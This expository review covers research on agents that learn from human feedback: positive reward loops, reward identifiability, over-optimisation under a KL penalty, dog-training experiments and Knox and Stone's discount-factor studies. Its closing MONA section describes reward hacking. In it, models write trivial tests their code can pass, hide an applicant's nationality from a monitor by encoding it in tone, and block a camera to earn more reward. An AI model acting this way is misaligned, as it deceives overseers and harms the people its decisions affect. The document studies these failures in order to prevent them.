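When predictions are stored in a table, a state that has received no feedback keeps its initial prediction. Knox and Stone set all initial predictions and values to 0. If the trainer mostly disapproves, the states she hasn't judged then look better than those she has, so the agent goes to explore them. If she mostly approves, they look worse, and the agent tends to stay where it has already been.

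For an agent that plans over the whole grid, the initial entries in the value function soon stop mattering. Each sweep multiplies their influence by at most the discount factor γ, so with 40 sweeps per step and γ = 0.99, less than 2 per cent of it remains after ten steps. The influence of the reward model's initial predictions does not fade with more planning, which only spreads their effects to other states.

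Planning over every state isn't feasible in large tasks, so Knox and Stone also tried a version of the robot that mostly updates states near its current position. Many distant states never received an update and kept their initial value of 0. Knox and Stone suspect that the trainers' tendency to give positive feedback raised the value of nearby states above that of distant ones, so the robot stayed among the nearby states. The trainer then had no chance to comment on moves close to the goal, so the robot couldn't learn the rewards that make the goal worth reaching unless it got there first.

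When a reward model shares parameters across states, its prediction for a state that received no feedback is its initial prediction plus any changes caused by feedback on other states. If the network starts from random weights, even the initial prediction is arbitrary.

### What unlimited feedback leaves open

Feedback on more states would correct many of these errors, but not necessarily all. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what remains undetermined even with unlimited data. They assume a finite number of states and actions, a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, and a person whose answers exactly follow the statistical model that the learner assumes. The learner may assign any reward to any step, so feedback on one step doesn't affect the predicted rewards for others through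 shared features. They ask whether reward functions that fit all the data equally well also have the same best policies.

For comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the results are reassuring. If the person can compare clips of any length, including an empty clip, her choices determine the reward for every possible step. To prove this, Skalse and colleagues compare a single step with an empty clip, whose return is 0. If she prefers the step with probability P, its reward must be

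R = log [P / (1 − P)]

A step that the person giving feedback prefers to no step at all 73 per cent of the time has a reward of 1. Comparing steps with no step fixes the constant that could otherwise be added to every step's reward without changing comparisons between clips of equal length. But it also requires the person to say whether a step is better than no step at all, which is not an easy question to answer.

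If a person compares only complete runs from the starting states, her choices determine the return of each run up to a constant that is the same for all runs. The rewards for single steps can still differ by potential shaping. Suppose two reward functions give returns that differ by the same amount on every run. For runs that share an opening stretch and then reach state s, the opening adds the same amount to each, so the two functions' returns from s onwards must also differ by a fixed amount, which depends only on s. That amount serves as the potential Φ(s), and the difference between the two rewards for any step is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). This shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so the ambiguity is harmless. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) restates the conclusion that such comparisons determine the best policy if people see everything that happens.

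This is consistent with the proof by Knox and colleagues that comparisons can fail to determine the best policy in tasks that end early. Their proof covers comparisons in which a constant added to the reward cancels out. Skalse and colleagues instead fix the reward after a final state at zero and let the person compare runs that end early with runs that don't.

If a person never makes mistakes, her choices show which outcome is better but not by how much. The size of the difference can change which choice is best. Suppose a one-step task offers either a certain reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 3 or 0 with equal chances. The gamble is better because it averages 1.5. If the 3 is changed to 1.5, the three outcomes stay in the same order, but the gamble now averages 0.75 and the certain reward is better. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people make more mistakes when two options are close in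 value, so the rate of mistakes can be used to work out the difference. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and they think real data are unlikely to meet such assumptions perfectly.

The results also assume that the agent acts in the environment it learned in. Suppose that during training a lever opens the left or the right door with equal probability, and that the true reward is 1 in both cases. A reward function that gives 101 for the left door and −99 for the right also averages 1, so a learner that sees only an expert's choices of action cannot tell the two functions apart. Now suppose that in use the lever opens the left door 60 per cent of the time. The true average is still 1, but the alternative's is 21. Other pairs of rewards that average 1 in training could produce any average in use, because there are two rewards to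 choose and only two averages to match. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result for any data that can be calculated from the action values Q, including expert demonstrations.

Clips avoid this problem if they show which door opened. But comparisons of complete runs still do not constrain the learned rewards for states that no run in the training environment can reach. If an agent meets such states later, the rewards it receives there depend mostly on how the reward model generalises.

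### Low training error and high regret

In practice, feedback is limited and reward models have errors. A developer can measure a model's average error on situations like those in the training data, but the important measure of the agent's behaviour is its *regret*, the difference in true return between the best policy and the one it learns. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) argues that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

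A reward model can fit its training data exactly and still lead an agent to choose a state the trainer would have rated badly. Suppose the training data contain only state A, with a reward of 1, and an unrelated state C, with a reward of 0.5. The model fits both exactly but predicts 0.6 for state B, where the trainer would have given −1. An agent choosing between B and C therefore picks B.

Data that cover everything do give a guarantee. Let ε be the average absolute error, and suppose every pair of state and action makes up at least a share p of the data. The error on any one pair is then at most ε/p, since a larger error would push the average above ε by itself. Summed over time, the predicted return of any policy is wrong by at most ε/[p(1 − γ)]. The model may underrate the best policy by this much and overrate the agent's chosen policy by as much again. If the agent finds the policy with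 the highest predicted return, then

regret ≤ 2ε / [p(1 − γ)]

The guarantee is weak when p is small. Suppose a language model answers a single prompt, so that later rewards don't matter and γ = 0. In the data, 10 per cent of responses are good, with a true score of 1, and 89.9 per cent are plain, with a true score of 0. The remaining 0.1 per cent are flawed responses that also deserve 0, but the reward model gives them 2. It scores everything else correctly, so its average error is only 0.002. But a policy that maximises the predicted score produces only flawed responses, and its regret is 1, the worst possible. For the formula to guarantee a regret below 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.00005. Most of the responses a language model could write are far rarer than one in a thousand, so no realistic average error is low enough to give a useful guarantee.

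Theorists of offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records, have found weaker conditions that suffice. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that an algorithm can do about as well as any target policy whose behaviour the data cover, and that some condition of this kind is necessary. The data need not cover other behaviour, but the learner then has to be cautious where coverage is poor. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this approach as pessimism, in which the learner lowers its estimates for actions that the data cover poorly. In the example, lowering the estimates for only the flawed responses by more than 1 would rank the good ones highest.

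A designer can also collect feedback where it is missing. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the algorithm simulates the policy it has learned and collects comparisons of the resulting behaviour. Its regret bound then no longer depends on how well earlier feedback covered the rewards.

### What a penalty on drift can repair

Developers of language models commonly rely on the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference policy it started from. The policy that maximises predicted score minus τ · KL has a simple form:

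π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp [r(y)/τ]

It multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor that grows with the predicted score. Suppose the reference policy produces good, plain and flawed responses in the same proportions as in the data above.

| τ | Share of flawed responses | Average predicted score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
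| 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 17.5% | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 58.3% | 1.56 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 2.00 | 0.005 |

As the penalty weakens, the predicted score keeps rising while the true score peaks and then collapses, a pattern called over-optimisation. A well-chosen τ makes the policy much better than the reference, but the right choice depends on how large and how rare the reward model's errors are, which the developer doesn't know. Flawed responses also keep the highest predicted score, and the true score doesn't come close to the maximum of 1 at any setting.

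A penalty of τ = 1 would not be safe against every error, although it looks safe in this table. Suppose one in a million responses is flawed and the reward model gives flawed responses a reward of 20. The average error is 0.00002, a hundred times smaller than before, but with τ = 1 the policy produces flawed responses 99.8 per cent of the time.

Developers can avoid such extreme scores by clipping or normalising them. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) notes that this is routine and calls a reward model with unbounded output "rather unrealistic". It proves that, with bounded scores, reinforcement learning on the policy's own fresh responses can perform well even when the data cover only part of what the policy might do. In the one-in-a-million case, clipping scores at 2 would keep flawed responses to about six in a million at τ = 1. Clipping at 2 would not change the example in the table,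 where the wrong score is already 2.

The penalty's protection also depends on how far developers let the policy move from the starting model. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a 2022 result in which the KL divergence from the starting model exceeded 25 during training. At a divergence of 25, a policy can always give a response that the starting model would produce once in 72 billion attempts. Annotators who judge samples from the starting model would almost certainly never see that response.

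## How people give feedback

The examples so far used proportions of approval and disapproval chosen to suit the calculation. Experiments with real trainers show which proportions are realistic. They also provide evidence about whether people intend approval as a reward for the agent to collect or as a comment that the action was right.

### More approval than disapproval

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had untrained people teach a simulated robot a new task by controlling its reward signal. By Thomaz and Breazeal's count, 69.8 per cent of the feedback was positive. Knox and Stone found the same tendency towards positive feedback, which they call *reward positivity*, in data from their earlier experiments, where 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward.

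Trainers can give mostly positive feedback without being lenient. If a trainer approves of every right action and disapproves of every wrong one, 70 per cent of her feedback will be positive when the agent is right 70 per cent of the time. Feedback from the start of training is more informative, because the robot was usually at its worst then. Even then, 16 of the 18 trainers gave mostly positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may use approval to motivate the learner. Their trainers also used the reward signal to guide the robot towards what it should do next. A method like TAMER, which credits feedback to actions in the previous second, would attach approval meant as guidance to the wrong action.

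When trainers stay silent about mistakes, a larger share of their feedback is approval, which also skews it towards the positive. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) had students and amateur dog trainers teach an animated dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points around the edge, and the trainer could reward the dog's choice of direction, punish it or do nothing. In 125 of 227 cases, the trainer rewarded most right moves and did nothing after most wrong ones. In 93 cases the trainer usually responded to both, and in only 6 the trainer usually punished mistakes and ignored successes. The studies had 169 participants, some of whom trained more than one dog, so the 227 cases are probably training sessions.

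If a trainer ignores mistakes, almost all her feedback is approval, even when the dog is wrong nine times in ten. Her feedback also creates the kind of positive circuit that kept the robot pacing at the start of the report. According to *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), some trainers go further and approve of poor performance. The paper argues that researchers have overlooked how a robot's looks may affect the feedback people give it.

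### A loop through the garden

The 2015 dog-training experiment by Ho and colleagues shows in detail how ordinary feedback creates a positive circuit. A dog should cross a garden, drawn as a three-by-three grid of tiles, from the bottom left to the house at the top right. The correct route goes up two tiles and then right two tiles, which avoids the flowerbeds on the four tiles at the bottom right. Each of 39 online participants watched 24 dogs make one move each, which covered every possible move on the grid. They rated each move on a slider from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to treats (1).

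Ho and colleagues had a rating for every move, so they could add up the feedback along any route. They chose a loop of six moves: up, up, right, down, down, left. The dog follows the path until it is one step from the house, cuts back through two flowerbeds and steps out where it started. A trainer would call four of these moves right and two wrong. The feedback for the loop totalled +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants.

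Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the same ratings and extended the experiment in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. They worked out how an agent with γ = 0.99 would maximise each participant's feedback. For 38 of the 39 participants, the agent kept returning to tiles it had already visited. Few participants seem to have assumed that dogs care only about the next reward, since 35 participants said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises, the same mix as in the loop, than nothing at all.

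These loops did not depend on ratings being positive on average. The average rating over all moves was −0.03, which is not significantly different from zero. Half of the 24 moves end in a flowerbed, so participants had many moves to disapprove of. But even a trainer who is strict on average can leave one loop in which approval outweighs disapproval, and one is enough for a far-sighted agent to exploit.

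The kind of reward made little difference either. In a further experiment, Ho and colleagues gave 40 people a slider with only physical rewards and punishments, such as a biscuit or a shock, and another 40 a slider with only praise and scolding. In the first group 36 people rewarded at least one loop, and in the second 35 did.

### Judging moves and judging places

Ho and colleagues grouped the original 39 participants by the similarity of their ratings and found two large groups of 17 people each. One group gave *action feedback*, approving of right moves and disapproving of wrong ones. The other group, the trainers mentioned earlier who praised any step on the path, judged only the tile the dog stepped onto, so they disapproved of any step into a flowerbed. Ho and colleagues call this *state training*. The remaining five people fitted neither pattern. The 2019 analysis measured similarity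 differently and put 15 people in the action-feedback group and 16 in the state-training group, so the exact counts depend on the method.

The two habits affect a learning agent differently. In the table, every approval counts as praise (0.5) and every disapproval as a scolding (−0.5). The table also includes a trainer who gives action feedback but ignores mistakes, as many of Loftin and colleagues' participants did.

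| Trainer's habit | Step towards the house | Step back along the path | Pacing, one lap | Six-move loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action feedback | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Action feedback, silent about mistakes | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +2 |
| State training | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | +1 |

A far-sighted agent earns a positive total from the six-move loop in every row. If the trainer gives action feedback, whether or not she comments on mistakes, a step towards the house always earns more than a step back, so a myopic agent walks to the house in four moves. If she uses state training, both directions earn 0.5 and the myopic agent has no reason to prefer either.

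If the myopic agent breaks such ties at random and the trainer gives extra reward for entering the house, the agent needs 10 moves on average to cover the four-move route. Without the extra reward, it needs 16. A learned reward model would rarely predict exact ties, but its small errors could slow the agent even more. If they favoured stepping forward from one tile and back from the next, the agent would move back and forth between the two tiles until new feedback changed the predictions. Setting γ to 0 therefore helps only if the feedback distinguishes the right action from the others.

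State training does not seem to come from misunderstanding the task. Of the 17 people who did it, 12 mentioned the house when they described what the dog should learn. Ho and colleagues suggest that some trainers may be teaching the dog to stay on the path before they teach it the whole route. Trainers may also expect the dog to recognise paths and flowerbeds as kinds of place. A reward model could represent the garden in the same way, using only the type of tile the dog steps onto. It would then predict the same approval for both directions along the path, even if the trainer gave perfect action feedback.

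People outside the state-training group also often approved of moves in both directions. In the experiment with 80 people, 55 approved of moving back and forth between at least one pair of neighbouring path tiles.

### One dog over many days

People might stop giving these loops positive total feedback once they see a dog making progress. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 37 people each train a single dog over eight "game days". The dog's moves followed a script, but the participants thought it was responding to them. The dog improved over the first five days, walked straight to the house on the sixth and seventh, and made the six moves of the loop on the eighth. The participants' feedback for the loop added up to +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total.

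Praise for correct steps declined as the dog improved. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before it made the loop. Total feedback for the loop averaged only +0.19, which Ho and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Trainers still rewarded the correct steps that led up to the house, by an estimated 0.43 per step. Long experience with a successful dog may therefore remove the net reward for this loop, though the experiment didn't test others, such as pacing on the path. It also might not help an agent that learns from a reward model, because a model fitted to all of a trainer's feedback would also reflect her more generous early ratings.

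### The same step after different behaviour

When trainers give less praise over time, they may be tired, or they may be judging each action against what they have come to expect from the learner. MacGlashan and colleagues separated these explanations in an online experiment where participants had to teach a dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing a patch of green cells. The researchers varied the dog's earlier behaviour while keeping the number of episodes the same. A bad dog walked straight through the green, a middling dog avoided it by a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

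Each participant trained a dog for three episodes. In the first two, the dog's behaviour was bad, middling or good, depending on the participant's group. In the third, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared how the groups rated the first step of the third episode, on a scale from −50 to 50.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
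| Middling | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

On average, participants approved of the step when it was an improvement and disapproved otherwise. Ratings after bad behaviour differed clearly from those in each of the other groups, but the middling and good groups did not differ significantly. Tiredness can't explain this result, since all participants had rated a similar amount of behaviour. But the researchers had told participants beforehand whether their dog was bad, middling or good, which may have strengthened the effect.

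MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles an advantage measured against the agent's current policy, and they built a learning algorithm, COACH, on that idea. The ratings only partly support this conclusion. A middling dog that takes its usual detour does no better or worse than its current policy, so its rating should have been about zero, but it was −18.3. The optimal advantage, which measures an action against the best policy, doesn't fit the ratings either, because it would be the same negative number in all three groups. Trainers seem to have used both standards, crediting improvement but remaining dissatisfied with a dog that kept taking the detour.

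A reward model that receives only the state and the action cannot represent this dependence. If each group supplied a third of the labels, the model would predict about −6.4 for the step, which matches none of the three groups. Its predictions would also change with the share of labels that came from early in training.

Other studies find that trainers respond to what they think the learner can do. *Sophie's Kitchen*, the MIT Media Lab's page on its robot-teaching studies, reports that people changed how they rewarded the agent as they understood it better. It recommends that an agent show what it is about to do, for example by looking at the object it will use. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) finds that people teach differently when a robot makes errors, whether they choose from fixed options or teach freely.

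### Reward to collect or comment to interpret

An agent that treats feedback as communication tries to infer the trainer's target policy π\* instead of adding up her approvals. Ho and colleagues formalise this inference with Bayes' rule:

P(π\* | feedback) ∝ P(π\*) · P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π\*) · P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π\*) · …

Here P(π\*) is the probability the agent assigns to a target policy before any feedback. Each other factor is the probability that a trainer with that target policy would have given feedback f after action a in state s.

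Suppose the agent assigns equal probability to the trainer wanting it to go left or right at a certain tile. It assumes she approves of correct actions 80 per cent of the time and wrong ones 20 per cent. If she approves of a step to the left, the probability that left is correct rises to 80 per cent. A second approval raises it to 94 per cent and a third to 98 per cent. More approvals increase the agent's confidence, but they don't make it worthwhile to go back for another.

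Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) give a theoretical reason to prefer this reading in *Social is special*. They argue that human feedback usually carries information about an action's value, which already includes the value of what the action leads to. Opening a jar of honey, for example, is valuable because of the honey inside. If a teacher approves when the learner opens the jar and again when it reaches in, a learner that adds up the approvals counts the honey twice. Their argument also applies when the teacher leaves. A toddler whose mother has encouraged her to open a box may keep trying alone, but a learner that only wanted the encouragement would have no reason to continue.

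The loops in the rating experiments are weaker evidence about what trainers intend. They show that people's feedback works badly as a set of incentives, but people who mean to set incentives also create such loops. Randløv and Alstrøm did so with their bicycle, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that even people who understand reinforcement learning commonly make this mistake.

A better test is whether trainers change their feedback once a learner exploits it. Ho and colleagues ran three such experiments, each with 180 people and a learner that responded to their feedback. Four of the six learning algorithms maximised reward, either by trial and error or by planning, and two inferred the trainer's target policy. Training lasted ten game days, each ending after ten steps or when the learner reached the house. In one experiment the learner was a child called Alex, whom participants had to teach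 to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

All the algorithms learned to stay on the path, but only those that inferred a target policy learned the whole task reliably. The reward-maximising dogs tended to collect praise on the path without going into the house. Every algorithm learned the route when the researchers simulated trainers who rewarded only arrival and punished steps into the garden or backwards. Human trainers, however, didn't reduce their praise for steps along the path any more for reward-maximising learners than for the others. In the first experiment they even gave slightly more of this praise to dogs that planned than to dogs that learned by trial and error, although the planners were better at exploiting it.

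This persistence favours the communicative reading, but it doesn't settle what people intended. A trainer who meant her praise as an incentive might also have failed to work out, in at most 100 steps, why the dog would not go inside. The distinction matters less for someone designing an agent, because whatever the trainers intended, their feedback taught agents that inferred a target policy and misled agents that added it up.

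The cornfield study supports the same conclusion in a task without loops, because the dog's move did not affect where the next rat appeared. Loftin and colleagues compared an algorithm that treats feedback as evidence about the right action with two that average it as numerical reward. The first algorithm reached a fully correct policy in 53 per cent of sessions, and the other two did so in 17 and 19 per cent. In a second study, a version of the first algorithm that also inferred what each trainer's silence meant reached a correct policy in 50 per cent of sessions, compared with 23 per cent for the original version. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from interpreting silence correctly.

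The data therefore favour communication over reward as an account of feedback, but they do not support the simplest communicative model, in which approval means "right" and disapproval means "wrong". That model doesn't explain state training, why people praise a dog less as it improves, or why participants in MacGlashan and colleagues' study approved of a mediocre step by a dog that had done badly before.

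### From virtual dogs to other learners

Most of this evidence comes from tiny grids and people recruited online. On a grid of nine tiles, a trainer can judge every move, and researchers can check every loop. A larger task contains far more loops but gives the trainer fewer chances to comment on each. These experiments can't show which effect matters more, and they don't test how a neural reward model would generalise the feedback.

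In the experiments by Ho and by MacGlashan, participants also had to respond to every move before they could continue. Doing nothing was an option they had to choose, so these studies provide little evidence about trainers who look away or lose interest. Participants knew they were training virtual dogs or, in one experiment, a virtual child. Ho and colleagues did not test how people would teach a learner presented as a robot or an artificial intelligence. Several of the main studies share authors. Littman worked on all of the dog experiments described here, and MacGlashan, Ho and Loftin each worked on more than one. Agreement among these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

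Annotators who compare two responses from a language model rank them rather than score them against zero, so reward positivity has no direct counterpart in their feedback. State training might have a counterpart if annotators favour a type of answer, such as a polite or thorough one, whether or not it addresses the question. A reward model could then learn to score the type of answer, much as a dog trainer's feedback can teach the value of being on the path without teaching which way to walk. The dog experiments make this a reasonable hypothesis, but they don't estimate how often annotators favour answers this way.

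## Experiments that vary how far ahead the agent looks

The dog experiments compared ways of interpreting feedback. Knox and Stone instead had every agent treat predicted approval as reward to add up over time, and varied how much later reward counted. Their six experiments also varied whether the task ended at the goal and how thoroughly the agent planned.

### Old feedback, new discount factors

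The first experiment reused feedback from an earlier study, in which 19 people had taught a TAMER agent to drive a simulated car to the top of a hill. Knox and Stone fitted a reward model to each trainer's feedback, froze it, and had a new agent learn from it for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors. They ended an episode after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top, so the worst possible result was 400 steps in every episode.

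All 19 reward models led to that result at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. Predicted reward rose as performance fell. With all 19 models, the agent collected more predicted reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents at γ = 1, and each repeated roughly the same circuit until time ran out. The agents drove well early in training, some for longer than others, then quickly sank to the worst score. A developer who stopped training early could have mistaken this set-up for a good one.

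Each reward model stayed the same across all discount factors, so differences in feedback cannot explain the result. But these trainers had taught a myopic agent, and they might have started to punish a far-sighted car if they had watched it drive in circles.

### Live trainers in the episodic task

In the second experiment, people recruited online taught a robot on a 30-cell grid to find water as fast as possible. Each robot used one of five discount factors for both learning and acting. Training stopped after five trips to the goal or 300 steps. Knox and Stone had 42 usable sessions, between seven and ten for each discount factor.

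Success fell as γ rose. Robots with γ = 0 completed all five trips significantly more often than robots with γ = 0.9 or γ = 1, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 could be due to chance. Knox and Stone then searched the 42 finished reward models for loops with a positive sum and found at least one in 35 of them (83.3 per cent). The article's own preview gives 86.6 per cent for this result, and *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), also by Knox and Stone, gives 66.7 per cent. The later article reports 66.7 per cent as the share of trainers whose feedback was mostly positive.

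All ten reward models from the γ = 0 sessions contained a positive circuit, yet those robots succeeded most often. The circuits did no harm because the robots never added up their rewards.

Trainers adapted to far-sighted robots. Everyone who trained a robot with γ = 0 gave mostly positive feedback, but at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 most trainers gave more punishment than reward. One person with a γ = 0.9 robot reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Half of the trainers who punished more than they rewarded still left at least one positive circuit. At each discount factor, the robots that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of positive to negative feedback than any robot that did.

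### Letting the robot carry on

In the third experiment, Knox and Stone used the continuing version of the task and collected 107 usable sessions with the same five discount factors. This time γ = 0.99 had the highest share of fully successful robots, although the differences among the discount factors below 1 were small enough that they could be due to chance. Positive feedback was no longer a handicap, and at γ = 0.9 and below, robots that received more of it tended to be more successful. Knox and Stone knew of no earlier case of a far-sighted agent learning successfully from live human reward.

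Success rates alone were no reason to prefer γ = 0.99 to γ = 0, so Knox and Stone tested the successful robots away from the route they had learned. First they started each robot in ten cells off the shortest path, some of which it might never have visited in training. Of the 19 successful robots with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten cells within 100 steps. Robots with lower discount factors did so less often.

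They then put an obstacle on the shortest path, two cells below the goal, and set the predicted reward for walking into it to zero. Nine of the 19 robots with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 found another way round. So did one of 14 with γ = 0.9 and one of 12 with γ = 1, but none with γ below 0.9.

A myopic robot is guided only by the approval it predicts for single moves, so it has no reason to take a detour the trainer never commented on. A far-sighted robot has also assigned a high value to the cells near the goal, and it can plan a new route to them. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because robots with different discount factors may have visited different cells during training. Ten of the 19 far-sighted robots also failed to get round the obstacle. Still, the result shows that when a designer sets γ to 0, a change in the surroundings can make the trainer's lessons useless even though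 the goal hasn't moved.

### Updating only nearby states

Knox and Stone's fourth experiment used the local planner, which mostly updates states near the robot, as many learning algorithms do. With γ = 0.99, it simulated runs of up to 40 moves from the robot's current cell and updated the moves on those runs.

In the continuing task, the median robot with the local planner took 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for robots that updated every cell. Knox and Stone attribute the delay to reward positivity, which makes updated cells look better than distant cells whose values are still 0.

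Suppose the predicted approval in a nearby loop averages 0.1 per step. With γ = 0.99, repeated updates raise the loop's value towards 10. If the model predicts +1 for a step towards the goal, into a cell that the planner has never updated, that step appears to be worth only 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 1. The robot therefore stays in the loop, and the planner updates the loop's cells again. The continuing task gives the agent a reason to reach the goal only if its values reflect what comes after the goal.

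More computing power would have helped little. The robot has four possible moves in each cell, so each extra move ahead quadruples the number of paths. Four times as many updates would have deepened the planner's exhaustive search by less than one move. A designer could instead set all initial predictions high to make unexplored cells attractive, but the robot would then spend a long time doing things the trainer had already discouraged. Knox and Stone suggest starting from a realistic estimate of average reward, but they did not test this.

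They also ran the local planner in the episodic task and found no clear difference in overall success from the continuing task. The robots may have kept what they had learned less well in the episodic task. Among those that completed a trip by the shortest route early on, 7 of 9 later relapsed in the episodic task, compared with 4 of 11 in the continuing one, but this difference could be chance.

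The fifth experiment used the car and its 19 frozen reward models again, but the task now continued after the car reached the top. The learning algorithm updated only the states the car visited. At γ = 0.99, the car took an average of 153 fewer steps per episode in the continuing task than in the episodic one. Performance was still poor above γ = 0.9. It was best at γ = 0.7, where the car was about eight steps faster than a myopic one, a difference that could again be due to chance.

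### When a weaker planner does better

Up to this point, a trainer in the episodic task could make a far-sighted robot go quickly to the goal simply by punishing every move, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the punishment. In the sixth experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the goal was. Falling in also ended the episode, so constant punishment would now send the robot into the pit.

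They compared the full planner with the local one in both the episodic and the continuing task, with γ = 0.99 and 14 to 16 trainers per group. The full planner in the continuing task again did best. In the episodic task, though, the local planner was significantly more likely than the full planner to reach the goal ten times. It also did better on the number of trips completed and the time to the first success, but neither difference was significant at the 5 per cent level.

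Knox and Stone suspect that the full planner was better at finding positive circuits, and that the local planner missed some of them, so its robots went to the goal instead. The pit may also have helped robots with the local planner by giving them an early destination from which they could collect feedback on new cells. In either case, optimising the learning objective more thoroughly did not improve performance on the task. Weak planning isn't a reliable safeguard, though, because it made robots much slower to succeed in the continuing goal-only task.

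Knox and Stone recommend, based on the six experiments, that agents learning from human reward either act myopically or treat the task as continuing. They favour myopia for practical use because an agent in a complex task has to update mainly nearby states. Two small simulated tasks are a narrow basis for general advice, and Knox and Stone warn that a different interface, set of instructions or algorithm might change the results.

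### From single replies to long tasks

When a language model trains on single replies, training credits every word in a reply with the reply's final score, so the model can learn to write early sentences that prepare for later ones. Training includes no reward from later replies, so changing the discount factor γ across replies has no effect.

This changes when developers add up scores over a whole conversation. Suppose a complete answer scores 0.9 and the satisfied user leaves. Half an answer scores 0.6 and leads to a follow-up question, and the second half also scores 0.6. The complete answer totals 0.9 and the divided one totals 0.6 + 0.6γ, so training favours dividing the answer whenever γ is above 0.5. This can happen even if the reward model scores each reply exactly as a person would.

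The horizon is harder to choose for agents that write software or operate a computer. Many useful steps, such as opening a file, achieve nothing on their own, so an agent that received credit only for immediate results would have little reason to take them. But if later rewards count towards earlier steps, the agent can also gain from an early step that makes a later judgement easier to pass.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

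In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to train agents for long tasks without rewarding them for later outcomes. The work, done mostly at Google DeepMind, targets multi-step *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy with at least two steps that are each necessary but not sufficient on their own.

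At each step, the agent learns to choose

a = argmax over a of [ r(s, a) + A(s, a) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, and A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person, a reward model trained on human judgements or another AI system, but it has to judge the action without observing what followed. In TAMER, too, the trainer considers an action's later effects so that the agent does not have to. Farquhar and colleagues see this division of work as a safeguard, because the agent then learns only long-term plans whose individual steps make sense to the overseer.

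An agent with a short horizon can still be competent. If the overseer's estimate equals V\*(s′), the value of the next state under the best policy, then r + V\*(s′) is the full value of the action, and choosing the action with the highest sum gives the best policy. If the overseer estimates what an expert would achieve from the next state, the agent performs at least as well as the expert, because at every step it can pick the expert's action or a better one.

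Adding up such approvals over time would repeat the double counting in the honey-jar example. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) describes the underlying difficulty, which is that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to it.

Farquhar and colleagues compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two that used language models, both methods received the same rewards for each step. Only ordinary reinforcement learning passed the reward for the second step back to the first.

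In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI rater checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code passed them but did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model received less measured reward but wrote code that did better on the held-back tests. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten random seeds per method. They had to prompt the model to act as a bad programmer at the start because it was otherwise too good at the problems to show much learning.

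In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. For one Welsh applicant whose income barely exceeded her expenses, it wrote that she had a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed her nationality to English and left everything else the same, it wrote that she had "very little disposable income".

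With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality made little difference to its score. The penalty for mentioning nationality may not be why the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning hid this information. In one run, the researchers mistakenly rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and that model still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

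The third environment was a grid in which an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected the first box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera's view and pushed in both boxes, while a fully myopic agent with good approval pushed in one and stopped. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to plan several steps ahead to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a horizon long enough for good performance but too short for the agent to learn to block the camera.

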